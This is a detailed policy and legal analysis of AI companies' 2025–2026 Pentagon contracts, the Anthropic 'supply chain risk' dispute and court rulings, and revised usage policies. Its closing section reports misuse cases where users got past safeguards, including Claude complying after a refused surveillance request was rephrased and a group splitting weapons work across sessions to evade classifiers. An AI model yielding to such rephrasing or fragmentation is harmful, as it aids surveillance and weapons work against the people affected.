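The Pentagon released more than 400 pages of contract documents in 2026, many heavily redacted. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, all four companies had agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The planned applications included logistics, intelligence, "warfighting" and automated decision-making.

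All four agreements also provided for the Pentagon and the companies to share information. The Pentagon could give the companies datasets for testing models on military tasks, briefings on its missions and the threats it faced, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would brief officials on how their models performed and where the technology was going, and would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. Google would also brief the Pentagon on how adversaries used AI. Some of these briefings would be classified.

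Engineers and policy experts from each company would join officials in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis or operation. The companies would also run "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" to predict the dangers of future models. The Pentagon hoped this exchange would lead to "iterative refinement" of the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

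A product's use usually drifts when a customer finds a use for a finished product, as Washington County's sheriff did with an Amazon service. Under the 2025 agreements, the makers would instead help the customer find uses and then adapt their models to them. Military work had therefore become an intended use of the prototypes, even though the companies' public pages still described general assistants.

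The papers largely match Anthropic's announcement, which had mentioned the prototypes, the exchange of information and the risk forecasting. They differ more from OpenAI's description, which emphasized administration. OpenAI may have described the projects it expected to do first, but the agreed purpose was much wider.

Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. Goodfriend also contrasted the companies' later promises on autonomous weapons with their agreement to work on "autonomous systems". The papers support the point about close collaboration. The contrast is weaker, because an autonomous system could be a supply vehicle or a program that defends a network, and the redactions make it hard to tell what the Pentagon meant.

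Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who had criticised OpenAI's rewrite in 2024, objected to the risk forecasting. Khlaaf argued that companies have a conflict of interest when they predict the dangers of their own products, and that independent assessments would serve the public better. The companies know more than anyone else about the models they are about to release, which is a good reason for the Pentagon to hear their forecasts but does not justify relying on them alone. When the Pentagon announced the awards, Khlaaf had already said in AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that commercial models posed a greater safety and security threat than models built for military purposes, and that nobody had properly assessed them.

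The agreements also expanded after the companies signed them. Later versions required the companies to deliver additional items, but the government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and commercial confidentiality, so outsiders can't tell which uses were added.

### The place of usage policies in the agreements

OpenAI said in June 2025 that everything the Pentagon did under their agreement "must be consistent with OpenAI's usage policies and guidelines" (Breaking Defense, 2025). In July, Anthropic cited its "strict usage policies" as one reason Claude suited national security work. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* reported that the contract for Anthropic's pilot on classified systems included the company's bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

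OpenAI was referring to a general policy that it could rewrite, and had rewritten the year before. Anthropic's two bans were part of its contract, so the Pentagon could not drop them without renegotiating. Neither the policy nor the bans let the company see what its customer was doing. OpenAI made this criticism of its competitors in February 2026, when it said that other laboratories had "relied primarily on usage policies" in national security work. It was defending its own new contract at the time, but the court's later account of Claude Gov supports the criticism in Anthropic's case.

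The passages The Intercept quoted from the 2025 papers include no limits on use, though the redacted parts may contain some. OpenAI says it rejected the request for "minimal refusal rates", and the Pentagon says the document containing that request was not the final version.

Tillipman, who studies government procurement, called this way of governing military AI "regulation by contract" and judged it "flexible yet profoundly inadequate" in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). The 2025 agreements support both parts of that judgment. Anthropic could negotiate limits that no law required, but the public had to wait a year for redacted copies, and each company negotiated its own terms.

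### Democracies, rivals and buyers

The companies defended their move into military work by arguing that democracies need capable AI to defend themselves and that authoritarian rivals will develop it whether or not American companies take part. Anthropic wrote of "maintaining technological leadership to protect against authoritarian misuse", and Google and Meta made much the same case. Outside the industry, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology supported OpenAI's work with Anduril in a newspaper article, *Partnership with AI companies is just what the military needs* (2024).

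Critics reply that a company's commitments last only until a buyer appears. The dates give each side some support.

| Company | Change in its rules | Defence use or agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January 2024: deletes its military ban | December 2024: Anduril; June 2025: Pentagon |
| Anthropic | June 2024: publishes exceptions | During 2024: agencies begin using Claude; July 2025: Pentagon |
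| Meta | November 2024: exempts the US and four allies | Some contractors already at work by the announcement |
| Google | February 2025: drops its exclusions | July 2025: Pentagon |

The evidence supports the claim about rivals fairly well. The ChatBIT paper appeared five months before Meta's exception, and in April 2024 the Chinese army's newspaper had already written about using AI to speed up weapons research. But the ChatBIT researchers got their model from Meta. The case shows that rivals will use whatever they can download, so it bears on releasing models openly as much as on selling them to the Pentagon. Meta replied that one outdated model was "irrelevant" when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI.

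Competition with China does not explain the timing very well, though. It was hardly new in February 2025, when Google dropped exclusions it had kept for six years and eight months. Companies that make this argument can also still disagree about which military uses to allow. Anthropic and Meta both relied on it, but Anthropic refused to support two military uses, while Meta did not name any forbidden use.

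The order of events at OpenAI and Google fits the critics' account. Google signed with the Pentagon five months after removing a restriction, and OpenAI did so 17 months after removing one. The order alone would not prove that they changed their rules to win the work, but their stated reasons leave little doubt about the motive. OpenAI said it wanted to pursue national security projects, and Google cited support for national security as one of its reasons.

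Taken literally, however, the critics' claim is wrong about Google. The Pentagon was already a paying customer in 2018, when Google decided to give up Maven and published the list of uses it would exclude. Google kept that commitment for years while the Pentagon was willing to buy, and dropped it when it wanted the business.

The critics' argument is harder to apply to Anthropic. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove all its usage restrictions before Claude could be added to GenAI.mil. According to the court, Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

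## The 2026 dispute over "all lawful purposes"

Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business in early 2026 because it refused to drop its last two bans, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted an "all lawful purposes" clause with no exceptions, and it declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" when the company kept the bans. OpenAI accepted the clause the same day but said its contract protected the same two limits. OpenAI published part of that contract, so outsiders can check much of this claim.

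### The ultimatum

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, began trading emails and draft contract language on 4 December 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. They were still negotiating on 9 January 2026, when the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" wording. Officials had 180 days to add it, according to Tillipman. The order therefore affected all four laboratories that had signed prototype agreements in 2025.

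Hegseth also told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks this instruction covers technical safeguards as well as contract terms. If so, a company could sign the clause and still displease the Pentagon because its model refused a lawful request.

Amodei defended Anthropic's limit on lethal autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude could not yet carry it out reliably and that mistakes would be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He told Michael that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models, not from doubts about the military's expertise. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

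According to Anthropic, its Pentagon contracts had never included either use. The Pentagon was therefore asking Anthropic to change its rule before either use was publicly known to have occurred.

Michael later gave another reason for distrusting Anthropic. One of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which Michael wrote "raised material doubts" about whether the company might make its software stop working. Press reports connected the episode with the 3 January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei said publicly that the company had never objected to a particular military operation. A commander might understandably worry about such a question, even though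 asking it is not the same as objecting.

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label more common for suppliers with links to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

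Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. He made the formal determination on 3 March. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

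### OpenAI and the other suppliers

Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon for classified work. They had negotiated it in a few days, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that it was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two red lines and had a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI lab, and that Anthropic did not deserve the designation.

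Many people did not believe that OpenAI had obtained what Anthropic could not. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store. In a post on X on 2 March, Altman announced amendments to the contract. Tillipman attributes them to this backlash, not to a formal legal review.

Other suppliers, including Google and Nvidia, soon agreed to "any lawful use", according to a press story reposted on the forum philosophy.cafe. By the start of May, the Pentagon had new agreements with six companies according to the website AI Directory, or seven by Martin's count. These contracts may differ, because each supplier could negotiate its own safeguards, as OpenAI did.

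Claude was harder to replace than the 180-day order implied. The military reportedly kept using it in operations in Iran after the designation. In September, officials still had classified work to move off Anthropic's models and expected to finish by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 31 August, Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, where the dispute had begun, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

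OpenAI and Google loosened their own rules in 2024 and 2025 and then signed contracts. In 2026, the customer wrote the rule and required companies to accept it as a condition of doing business.

### Two courts, two answers

According to Lawfare, Anthropic sued in California on 9 March and filed a second challenge in Washington the same day. It needed two cases because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under one of them.

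| | District court, California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A procurement statute with a narrow definition of supply chain risk | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which has a broader one |
| Decision | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Why the Pentagon acted, in the court's view | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
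| Effect | Strikes down the designation and blocks Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans | Leaves the designation in place |

In March, Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, temporarily blocked the measures. In August, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk.

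Much of Lin's reasoning concerned the Pentagon's own behaviour. The Pentagon had granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the usage limits were in force. A few days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. Immediately after the designation, officials were still pursuing a contract and told Anthropic that "we are very close here". The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of what the company had said in the press.

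Government lawyers argued in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them like hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). That description is fair, but it applies equally to the models the Pentagon bought instead.

The D.C. Circuit applied the 2018 law, which covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic argued that it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. The judges answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions for ever. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*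 (2026) reported that the judges also took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.

The two courts can both be right about their statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. The courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit, since he said in advance that the designation would follow if Anthropic refused the clause. But the ultimatum also weakens the security argument, because even if Anthropic had signed, it would still have trained each new version of Claude and had the same power to change it.

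Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Henderson also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (2026). On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed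 pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The California case may not be over either. The government had appealed Lin's temporary order in April, according to Law360's *Department Of War Appeals Injunction Over Anthropic Supply Chain Designation* (2026), and the press expected it to fight the final ruling too. In early December, Anthropic was free of one designation but still subject to the other.

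Even if Anthropic won completely in court, the Pentagon would not have to accept the company's limits. The California ruling protects a company from punishment for stating a limit, but Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes.

### What OpenAI's February clauses add to the law

The part of the contract that OpenAI published begins by allowing the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", as long as the use complies with applicable law, fits operational requirements and follows "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The reference to applicable law adds nothing to the word "lawful". Operational requirements are the military's own needs, so they are unlikely to restrict the Pentagon much. The protocols could be a real limit if they include OpenAI's, but the published wording does not specify whose protocols count.

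Under the contract, the system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The word "independently" leaves room for the system to help a person direct a weapon. The second condition matters more, because the ban applies only where another rule already requires human control, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy.

The next sentence requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment. It cites Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. This requirement would be odd in a contract that ruled out autonomous weapons altogether.

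The surveillance clauses also rely on existing rules. They require the Pentagon, when it handles private information for intelligence work, to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and other intelligence rules, all of which already bind it. The contract also forbids "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", but only "as consistent with these authorities". This would still allow monitoring under some constraint, and the Pentagon could argue that information on sale to anyone is not "private". The contract forbids domestic police work except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the military's part in law enforcement, and other laws permit it.

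Tillipman explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that repeating the law in a contract can still change the remedies, even if it doesn't change the scope of the restriction. OpenAI generally could not sue over a violation of someone else's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could treat the violation as a breach of its own contract. Anthropic had instead wanted exceptions that would apply even to uses the government considered lawful.

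The table compares OpenAI's red lines with the published text, including the March amendment.

| OpenAI's red line | What the contract forbids | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Mass domestic surveillance | Intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | Information about Americans that turns up in other work |
| Directing autonomous weapons | Independent direction where another rule requires human control | Cases where no rule requires it |
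| High-stakes automated decisions | Taking over decisions that another rule reserves for a human | All other high-stakes decisions |

The red lines are absolute and the clauses are conditional. OpenAI's technical safeguards would have to cover the difference.

### Whether the contract freezes the law

OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen it. This would add substantially to existing law, because OpenAI's models would still have to meet the old standard if Congress relaxed FISA or the Pentagon rewrote its weapons directive.

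The published wording gives this claim little support. As Tillipman notes in Washington Technology, the reference to Directive 3000.09 carries a date, 25 January 2023, which suggests the parties had a particular version in mind. But that date is in the sentence about testing, while the sentence about human control refers to law, regulation and Department policy in general, with no date. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are just part of the laws' names. Congress has amended both laws many times, and nobody would read the contract as restoring their original text.

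*All Lawful Use*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten from 1 March 2026, quotes OpenAI's national security lead as saying that the company meant the law as it stood at signing. The essay disputes that contracts work this way. A shared intention might help OpenAI in a dispute, but explicit wording would help much more. An unpublished clause could provide that wording, for example by adopting each law as it stood on a certain date.

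Even if the text were frozen, its interpretation could still change. The Pentagon decides first what the Fourth Amendment or FISA allows, and OpenAI would have to challenge that reading later.

### The March wording on purchased data

Companies collect and sell records of where phones go and what people do online. An agency that buys these records may not need the warrant it would need to seize them. AI makes the records more useful, because a model can combine scattered records into a profile of one person much faster than an analyst could. Under OpenAI's February text, the Pentagon could have argued that this work was lawful and that the data was not private.

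The 2 March amendment addresses this directly. Its first sentence prohibits the system from being "intentionally used" to conduct surveillance of Americans. A second sentence records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This is the clearest case where OpenAI's contract seems to forbid something the law may allow, and it is a real improvement on the February version.

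Tillipman has doubts about two parts of the new wording. Its first sentence opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which could reinforce the ban or make it depend on what those laws require. She prefers the second reading, because the rest of the contract also leaves interpretation to the government. The sentence about purchased data does not repeat the phrase, but it explains "this limitation" and so may be subject to the same condition.

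Tillipman also doubts the word "intentionally", warning that without a definition of domestic surveillance, the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition". For example, an analyst might ask the model to find a foreign agent's contacts in purchased phone location data, and the answer might include the daily movements of several Americans. The Pentagon could say that it was looking for a foreigner and that the rest was incidental.

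OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. This may matter more in practice than the wording about intent, because it keeps the agencies that do the most surveillance from using the system. However, the assurance does not appear in the two sentences of contract language that OpenAI quoted, and a later agreement could end it.

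### Cloud deployment, classifiers and cleared staff

OpenAI relies on technical controls where the contract's clauses might fall short. It supplies its models only through the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a computer aboard a drone. It runs its own "safety stack", a set of protections around the model that includes misuse classifiers it can update. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and safety researchers with clearances stay involved. OpenAI also says it can terminate the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms.

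This is an advantage over Anthropic's earlier arrangement, in which the contract was the only means of enforcement. A classifier can stop a forbidden request when someone makes it, whereas a contract dispute may take months or years, by which time the use has already happened.

Cloud deployment is a weaker barrier than OpenAI suggests, though. The company argues that fully autonomous weapons would require its models to run on edge devices. That is plausible for a drone that must work without a connection, but a model in a data centre can still help choose what a weapon hits. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude generated proposed targets in the Iran campaign through Palantir's Maven Smart System. People may have reviewed every proposal, but cloud deployment alone does not guarantee human review.

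The contract may also conflict with OpenAI's safety stack. If a classifier blocks a lawful request, the Pentagon can cite "all lawful purposes", and OpenAI can cite the "full discretion" it says it has over its safeguards. The published text does not settle which prevails. In his January order, Hegseth asked for models without constraints on lawful military use, which suggests the Pentagon would want the request allowed.

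Altman's remarks to employees suggested that OpenAI had limited bargaining power. He told them, "You do not get to make operational decisions", and said he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to accept them "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. OpenAI's control therefore depends partly on how much better its models are than those of a less restrictive supplier.

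Termination is a blunt remedy because it withdraws the whole system, and it cannot undo a use that has already occurred. It may also be unavailable in wartime. Tillipman cites another Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

OpenAI's legal remedies are also uncertain, because it has not disclosed what type of contract it signed. Under ordinary procurement rules, a supplier usually has to keep working during a dispute and seek money afterwards. Under a prototype agreement like the ones from 2025, a supplier has only the remedies it negotiated.

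The D.C. Circuit majority treated Anthropic's power to change Claude's behaviour through training as a risk to the Pentagon, whatever the company's motives. OpenAI has a more direct power, because it runs classifiers that can block requests while the military is using the system. The Pentagon accepted this arrangement, so OpenAI is in no immediate danger. But if they later disagree about a lawful use, the government could apply the same reasoning to OpenAI.

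### Who should set the limits

The government's argument starts with democratic authority. Voters elect the president and Congress, not the head of an AI company. If Congress has left a military use lawful, a supplier that forbids it replaces public policy with its own. A second, practical concern is that soldiers need to know a tool will work when they rely on it. Amodei accepted part of this argument, writing that the Pentagon, not private companies, "makes military decisions".

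But refusing to sell something is different from overruling the buyer. Tillipman argues in Washington Technology that contractors routinely restrict the government's use of their products. When an agency buys commercial software, it starts from the supplier's standard terms. In a prototype agreement, the two sides negotiate the terms. Anthropic stated its limits openly, and the Pentagon could buy from someone else, as it soon did. Hegseth's complaint about a "veto" is hard to reconcile with his remark that he had many other vendors.

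The complaint is stronger once the military depends on a product. A commander in the middle of a campaign cannot easily change suppliers, and the slow removal of Claude suggests that the Pentagon could not either. That dependence is a good reason to require a notice period or a transition plan, but a much weaker reason to require suppliers to permit every lawful use from the start. Amodei's offer to help with a handover would have partly met a notice or transition requirement.

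Anthropic's two limits also need separate arguments. Its objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. A maker knows a lot about how its model fails, so the Pentagon should give Anthropic's warning considerable weight. The objection would weaken as models became more reliable, which the Pentagon could test.

Anthropic's objection to surveillance was partly technical but mostly about what the law ought to allow. Anthropic has no special authority on that question, although it may still decline to sell. Its argument that the law lags behind the technology is persuasive, because legislators who left the purchase of phone records unregulated were probably not thinking of a system that could study millions of people at once. *All Lawful Use* adds that current laws on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons have wide loopholes, and that the Pentagon can change many of the rules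 itself.

An "all lawful purposes" clause treats uses that are lawful because Congress approved them the same as uses that are lawful because Congress never considered them, which weakens the appeal to democracy. The clause also lets the executive decide what is lawful as cases arise. Tillipman argues that Congress and the courts should answer these questions, because a contract binds only the parties that sign it. That objection also applies to Anthropic, which negotiated its limits in private. Those limits stopped protecting anyone from the Pentagon's use of AI once the Pentagon moved to other models.

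## The policies rewritten between July and November 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their rules while Anthropic's lawsuits were still pending. On 8 July, OpenAI published principles for national security and police work. These are less restrictive on weapons than the red lines it had announced in February. Anthropic published a new usage policy on 8 October, which took effect on 12 November. The policy describes the weapons and surveillance work it bans in more detail than before, but Anthropic can still relax its rules by contract for a government customer.

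### OpenAI's principles of 8 July

OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) applies the principles to all current and future partnerships with security agencies and police, including the Pentagon contract. David Kris, whom OpenAI calls a leading national security expert, helped run the drafting, which involved employees from research, safety, policy and government partnerships. OpenAI was expanding this business, and in the previous month had set up cyber-defence partnerships with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and several European countries.

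The principles describe what OpenAI will "support", so they govern which work it takes on. Customers have to follow them only as far as OpenAI writes them into contracts or builds them into the product.

The rewritten policies prohibit mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, and uses that evade the law or official oversight. The ban on evasion, which was not among February's red lines, covers war crimes and attempts to get around elections, audits or approval requirements.

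OpenAI gives priority to democratic governments but does not rule out others. It writes that some important American allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework", and that strategic alignment may count in their favour but is not decisive by itself.

### How the red lines changed

In February, OpenAI said nobody would use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI repeated this in its July announcement and called it "consistent" with its new principles, but the principles are looser. OpenAI now declines to support systems that pick and attack targets without "appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters". Under the principles, human judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action", but people must make informed decisions beforehand about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other limits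 on the system.

Suppose a commander sends drones to destroy missile launchers in one valley over the next two hours, and the software chooses each launcher and fires without asking for approval. February's red line would bar an OpenAI model from directing those drones, but the July principles might allow it if the commander understood the system and set tight enough limits. The two texts are consistent only if the red line prohibited less than it appeared to. On weapons, the principles are closer to the conditional wording of the Pentagon contract than to the red line.

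This approach is defensible. A system that shoots down incoming missiles may leave no time for a person to approve each shot, and a person who approves hundreds of targets an hour may be doing so in name only. OpenAI warns that reviewers may defer to the system or lack the time to check it, and says it will consider whether people can exercise real judgment. That is a better test than whether someone gave approval. But OpenAI does not define "appropriate", and it will apply the test itself.

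OpenAI also says in the principles that targeting is "not categorically disallowed". Reviewers give "heightened scrutiny" to systems that automate much of the targeting process, looking at how close the system is to the use of force and whether people can manage it. OpenAI does not exclude offensive operations either, because it thinks the same operation can often count as offence or defence depending on its purpose. In 2024, it presented its work with Anduril as protection against drones, a justification it would not need under the July principles.

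The new principles on surveillance are broader than the Pentagon contract in one respect, because they apply to any government and cover everyone within its jurisdiction, while the contract protects Americans. They define mass domestic surveillance as "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring", along with some specific abuses such as retaliating against people for exercising their rights. Oddly, the definition doesn't mention scale. A programme that monitored millions of people could fall outside it if a law authorised the monitoring and set some limit, perhaps on how long the agency kept the data.

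The principles are stricter than the contract on high-stakes decisions. Under them, no system should make or automatically trigger a decision that directly affects a person's liberty, safety or legal status, even where no other rule requires a human to decide.

### Precedents for employees only

OpenAI plans to decide case by case what "appropriate" means. It promises to review each opportunity through a set process, and expects the documented decisions to build up into "case law".

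Common law courts normally publish their reasons, so people outside a case can read the judgment, argue that their own case is different, and complain if a later judge ignores it. OpenAI says its precedents will be "shared with the company", as far as legal and security obligations allow. It also says it will communicate any resulting changes to the principles "directly", but doesn't say to whom.

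Sharing the decisions with employees still has some value. Some OpenAI staff signed the open letter supporting Anthropic's position in February, and staff could now object if a reviewer departed from an earlier decision. OpenAI cannot publish the details of classified work, but it could publish summaries that leave out the customer and the operation.

Without such summaries, the meaning of the principles could change while the public text stayed the same. Reviewers might first approve a model that sorts drone footage, then one that ranks the objects in it by military value, and later one that recommends the order in which to strike them. Each approval would look like a small extension of the last. Koops described this kind of imperceptible transformation, which outsiders could not detect from the published principles.

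In August, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) offered to help oversight bodies develop expertise and tools. Those bodies could use the help to judge OpenAI's precedents only if they also had access to the cases.

### Anthropic's policy of 12 November

Anthropic's usage policy covers everyone who uses Claude, including through a reseller or another company's product. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the policy with its September 2025 version. The number of sections that apply to all users grew from 14 to 15.

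The weapons section forbids customers from developing or operating software for weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement", and from putting weapons on drones or other vehicles.

The surveillance section forbids using people's location, biometrics, online activity, communications or associations to track them without their consent. Anthropic applies this to live tracking and to "analysis of previously collected data", and names face recognition, battlefield management and predictive policing as examples. A separate clause bans building or improving tools for such surveillance.

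Claude also may not "make or suggest" decisions about whom to investigate, arrest, charge or release, even if a qualified person reviews its output and the people affected know that AI was involved. Under those same conditions, an employer may let Claude rank job applicants.

Police may use Claude for legal research and analysis. Anthropic's 2024 policy also let them use it to look for missing people, but the new list of permitted uses omits this. A police force that wanted Claude to trace a missing person's phone would now seem to need a special contract, because the person cannot consent.

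### Clarification, new rules and dropped rules

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says most of the changes "are intended to clarify existing rules". This is largely true for weapons and surveillance, since the 2024 policy had already banned designing weapons and tracking people without consent, including for battlefield management. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* reported that law enforcement agencies felt stifled by an earlier version's section on policing and surveillance.

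A clarification can still affect customers. In *Claudes neue Usage Policy* ("Claude's new usage policy"), Cornelißen (2026) warned software teams that a client or their own lawyers could now hold the explicit wording against them. One of his examples is a feature that analyses the messages of identifiable employees. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, a help page with examples for AI agents, tells customers not to track people "without notification or consent". An employer might read that as permission to monitor staff after telling them, but the policy itself requires consent.

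Anthropic now requires customers who connect Claude to machinery that could injure people to have someone able to stop the machinery. The machinery must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection. Another new rule bans "sustained and needless" abuse of Anthropic's models.

According to Rijo, Anthropic can now restrict or close an account if it suspects a violation, whereas previously it had to learn of one. It has also added warnings and partial limits as possible responses. The lower threshold should help against customers who hide what they are doing, but it also exposes honest customers to more mistaken penalties.

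Anthropic dropped other rules altogether. The new policy no longer bans "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", though the old ban remained in force through the American midterm elections on 3 November. A campaign may now ask Claude to write a different letter to each voter based on age and party registration, as long as the letters do not deceive anyone. A campaign that built its voter profiles by monitoring people's online activity without consent could still break the surveillance rules. Rijo also found that the list of high-risk uses no longer included automatically generated news, so publishers no longer have to provide the human review required for uses on that list.

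Ending the voter-targeting ban is a substantive change, and "clarify" does not describe it. Companies have described very different revisions in similar terms. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) described its aim as "greater clarity and detail", and OpenAI said it had changed its policy "to be clearer" when it deleted its military ban in 2024.

Anthropic also added a statement that its policy does not "categorically prohibit use by any particular industry". A missile manufacturer can therefore use Claude for payroll but not for aiming and firing weapons. Under OpenAI's 2023 ban on "military and warfare", it was unclear whether such a company could use OpenAI's models for payroll.

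The clause on government exceptions predates these rewrites. ConductAtlas' *Government Customer Use-Restriction Carve-Out*, an entry in an archive of company terms, recorded the same wording in March 2026. ConductAtlas notes that Anthropic alone judges whether the safeguards in a government contract made under the clause are adequate.

Anthropic gave up the Pentagon's business in a dispute over two of its limits, but its policy still doesn't single them out. The policy covers both only through broader bans. It doesn't mark any ban as exempt from the government clause, and it doesn't say that no contract may remove the two limits.

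### The misuse Anthropic cited

Anthropic said the update drew on misuse it had observed over the past year in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cases that closely match the new wording.

In Mali, a consultant working for the security authorities used Claude to design a system that could intercept communications on all the country's mobile networks. The clause on building tools covers this work. Without it, the consultant might have argued that a ban on tracking people did not apply, because Claude wrote software and did not analyse the resulting dossiers. An Iranian unit used Claude to analyse hundreds of thousands of social media posts and chose 39 opposition accounts to monitor. The new wording covers this as analysis of data already collected. In China, a user linked to a police academy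 got Claude to name ten citizens for "control", a category that includes coercive questioning. Claude had refused an earlier request but complied after the user rephrased it.

The report also covers six cases involving conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. A small group in Russia designed a drone swarm whose onboard model could select a person as a target and trigger the detonation without human approval.

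Anthropic treated all of this as a violation of the old policy and banned the accounts. This supports its claim that the new bans on weapon software and surveillance tools are clarifications. It also means the clearer wording is more useful to customers who read the rules and intend to follow them. It will probably do little to stop users like these, who already knew enough to hide what they were doing. The Yemeni group, for example, split its work across sessions so that none revealed the whole project. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests, and the company has since introduced new classifiers to detect misuse for weapons development.

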